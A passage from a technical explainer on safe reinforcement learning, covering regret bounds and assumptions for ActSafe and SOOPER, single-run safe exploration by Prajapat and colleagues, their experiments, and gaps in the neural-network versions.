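where $\Gamma$ is the information quantity written $\gamma$ in the bound for ActSafe. The bound counts every episode from the first, so it limits the reward lost while learning.

Whether the average loss goes to zero depends on $\Gamma$. The bound grows more slowly than $N$ only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. For ten million episodes, $N^{1/7}$ is 10, so even ignoring constants, the bound is informative only if $\Gamma$ is below 10.

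The proof splits the loss in each episode into two parts. One is the ordinary regret of planning with an imperfect model. The other is the reward that the best policy itself would lose if the learner ran it with the fallback rule. At any step, the probability that the rule interrupts the best policy is at most about

$$\frac{\nu\,\mathbb E[\Sigma_t]}{\delta_c},$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the remaining model uncertainty along the path, $\nu$ is a constant and $\delta_c$ is the smallest slack the best policy leaves if the learner switches to the prior policy at the worst moment. As the model improves, interruptions become rare.

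This is why Wendl and colleagues assume that the optimum has some slack. The bound grows in proportion to $1/\delta_c$ and is infinite when $\delta_c$ is zero.

The proof needs slack in every possible history, not just on average, because the fallback rule uses the cost that has actually occurred. It therefore defines $\delta_c$ as the smallest slack over all histories. Suppose the limit is an average of one hot batch per shift, and the best policy has two hot batches in 30 per cent of shifts and none in the others. Its average is 0.6, well within the limit. But after the first hot batch in a shift, the running total reaches 1 and SOOPER must switch to its fallback. It would lose some reward in those shifts forever, however accurate its model of the dynamics. The bound therefore applies when the best policy stays clear of the limit even in unlucky episodes.

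SOOPER is compared with the best feasible policy, not just the best reachable one. This is possible because the learner can test part of a distant policy without first certifying a chain of neighbours. The result depends on Wendl and colleagues' assumption that, from every state, the prior policy's cost is no higher than the best policy's. That includes states the prior policy would never enter on its own, such as a motor already hot from several fast batches. If a slow policy designed for a cool motor handles a hot one badly, the assumption fails. SOOPER then converges to the best policy from which the prior policy can always take over safely, which may be worse than the best feasible policy.

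### Simulated robots and a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, using five seeds each. To imitate the move from a simulator to a real machine, they trained the prior policy on altered dynamics and continued on the true ones. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also falls back on a safe policy, and with two standard constrained-learning methods that have no guarantee during training. All started from the same prior policy.

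SOOPER met the constraints throughout learning on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that met them. It also stayed safe and came close to the optimal reward on a cart-pole task where each observation was three small greyscale camera images. In another test, the prior policy came from two million recorded steps of a navigation task, and SOOPER earned more reward than the comparison methods while staying within the limit.

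The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that received commands 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and met the constraint throughout training in all five repetitions.

These tests don't compare SOOPER with a version of itself that has a smaller bonus, so the results support the method as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the expansion weight $b_2$. Wendl and colleagues say the ablations in their appendix, which vary parts of the algorithm, illustrate that each component plays a key role in performance and safety.

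### Learning in a single run

ActSafe and SOOPER both reset to a starting state after each episode. A drone in flight or a car on a track may have no reset. Prajapat and colleagues study a learner that has only one continuous run and must keep the system within known limits at every step, with high probability. They assume bounded noise.

The learner considers only plans from its pessimistic set, all of which end in a region already known to be safe. It picks one that would pass through a highly uncertain state under at least one plausible model.

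The drone may not reach that state, because the model behind the optimistic prediction may be wrong. But then it learns from the error. Suppose a plan has four steps, and an error in one step grows by a factor of at most 1.2 in each later step. Leaving out noise, if every one-step prediction were right to within 0.1 metres, the drone would end at most

$$0.1\times(1+1.2+1.44+1.728)\approx0.54$$

metres from the predicted position. If it ends 0.8 metres away, at least one prediction was off by more than 0.1 metres, and the new data help to correct it. If it ends close to the predicted path, it has visited the uncertain state as planned. It gains information in both cases.

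Prajapat and colleagues prove that after finitely many updates, the learner can certify every policy that is connected to its certified set and keeps a margin $\varepsilon$ from the limits. The learner may first need a few steps to reach the state where the policy starts. When there is noise, the margin must be at least an amount proportional to the largest disturbance.

A second version of the algorithm learns the dynamics only as far as the reward requires, much as GoOSE certifies only actions that might be worth taking. It keeps a way back to the safe region but doesn't have to return before planning again. Prajapat and colleagues prove that this version gets close to the best reward in finite time. They also derive a lower bound on how much data is needed to learn the dynamics. Their method matches this bound up to logarithmic factors for the squared-exponential kernel, but a larger gap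 remains for the less smooth Matérn kernel.

| | ActSafe | SOOPER | Prajapat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Expected cost per episode | Expected discounted cost per episode | State and action limits at every step |
| Resets | After each episode | After each episode | None |
| Source of safety | Closeness to a certified policy | Switch to a prior policy | Plans that end in a safe region |
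| Source of new information | A separate stage that seeks uncertainty | A bonus added to the reward | Plans that may reach uncertain states |
| Benchmark | Best policy within $H$ expansions | Best feasible policy, if the prior policy is cautious enough | Best connected policy with margin $\varepsilon$ |

In reported tests on simulated car racing and on drone navigation with aerodynamic effects, the learner quickly approached optimal behaviour without breaking the limits.

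### What the neural-network versions leave out

The proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER require a set of plausible models that contains the true one. A Gaussian process provides such a set if the assumed bound on the function's norm is correct. An ensemble of neural networks provides only a handful of models, and networks trained on the same data can all make similar wrong predictions. Wendl and colleagues report that ensembles gave reliable uncertainty estimates in their experiments, but this evidence covers only the tasks they tested.

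ActSafe's penalty for uncertainty has a similar weakness. A large enough penalty would make the predicted cost a valid upper bound, but As and colleagues tune its size as a hyperparameter. The solver they use to keep policies within the limit also assumes unbiased estimates of the costs and their gradients, which the networks don't provide. When As and colleagues replaced this solver with a Lagrangian method, ActSafe violated the constraints during learning, even with the same warm-up data.

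For SOOPER, the difficulty is the size of the bonus. The proof has to compare the uncertainty after the best policy's action with the uncertainty after the prior policy's action. Since the prior policy rarely tries actions far from its usual ones, the formula for the expansion weight $b_2$ contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{\delta_c}\exp\left(\frac{D_A^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right),$$

where $D_A$ is the width of the action range and $\sigma_a$ the spread of the prior policy's actions. With a range of 2 and a spread of 0.2, the exponential is $e^{50}$, or more than $10^{21}$. A bonus of that size would swamp any reward, so a usable program needs a far smaller one, which the regret proof doesn't cover. The learner cannot compute the formula in any case, because $\delta_c$ depends on the unknown optimum. In the linear problems, by contrast, the bonus depends only on the known safe action.

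A more basic gap is that ActSafe does not protect the learner during its 200,000 warm-up steps. As and colleagues suggest that these steps represent data collected under supervision, where unsafe behaviour does no harm. A simulator can also supply this data. In another test, ActSafe explored a simulated environment for 300,000 steps and then moved to one with different motor gearing or floor friction. Without pessimism and the special solver, it did not always transfer safely. Pessimism helped keep it within the limit, but sometimes lowered the reward.
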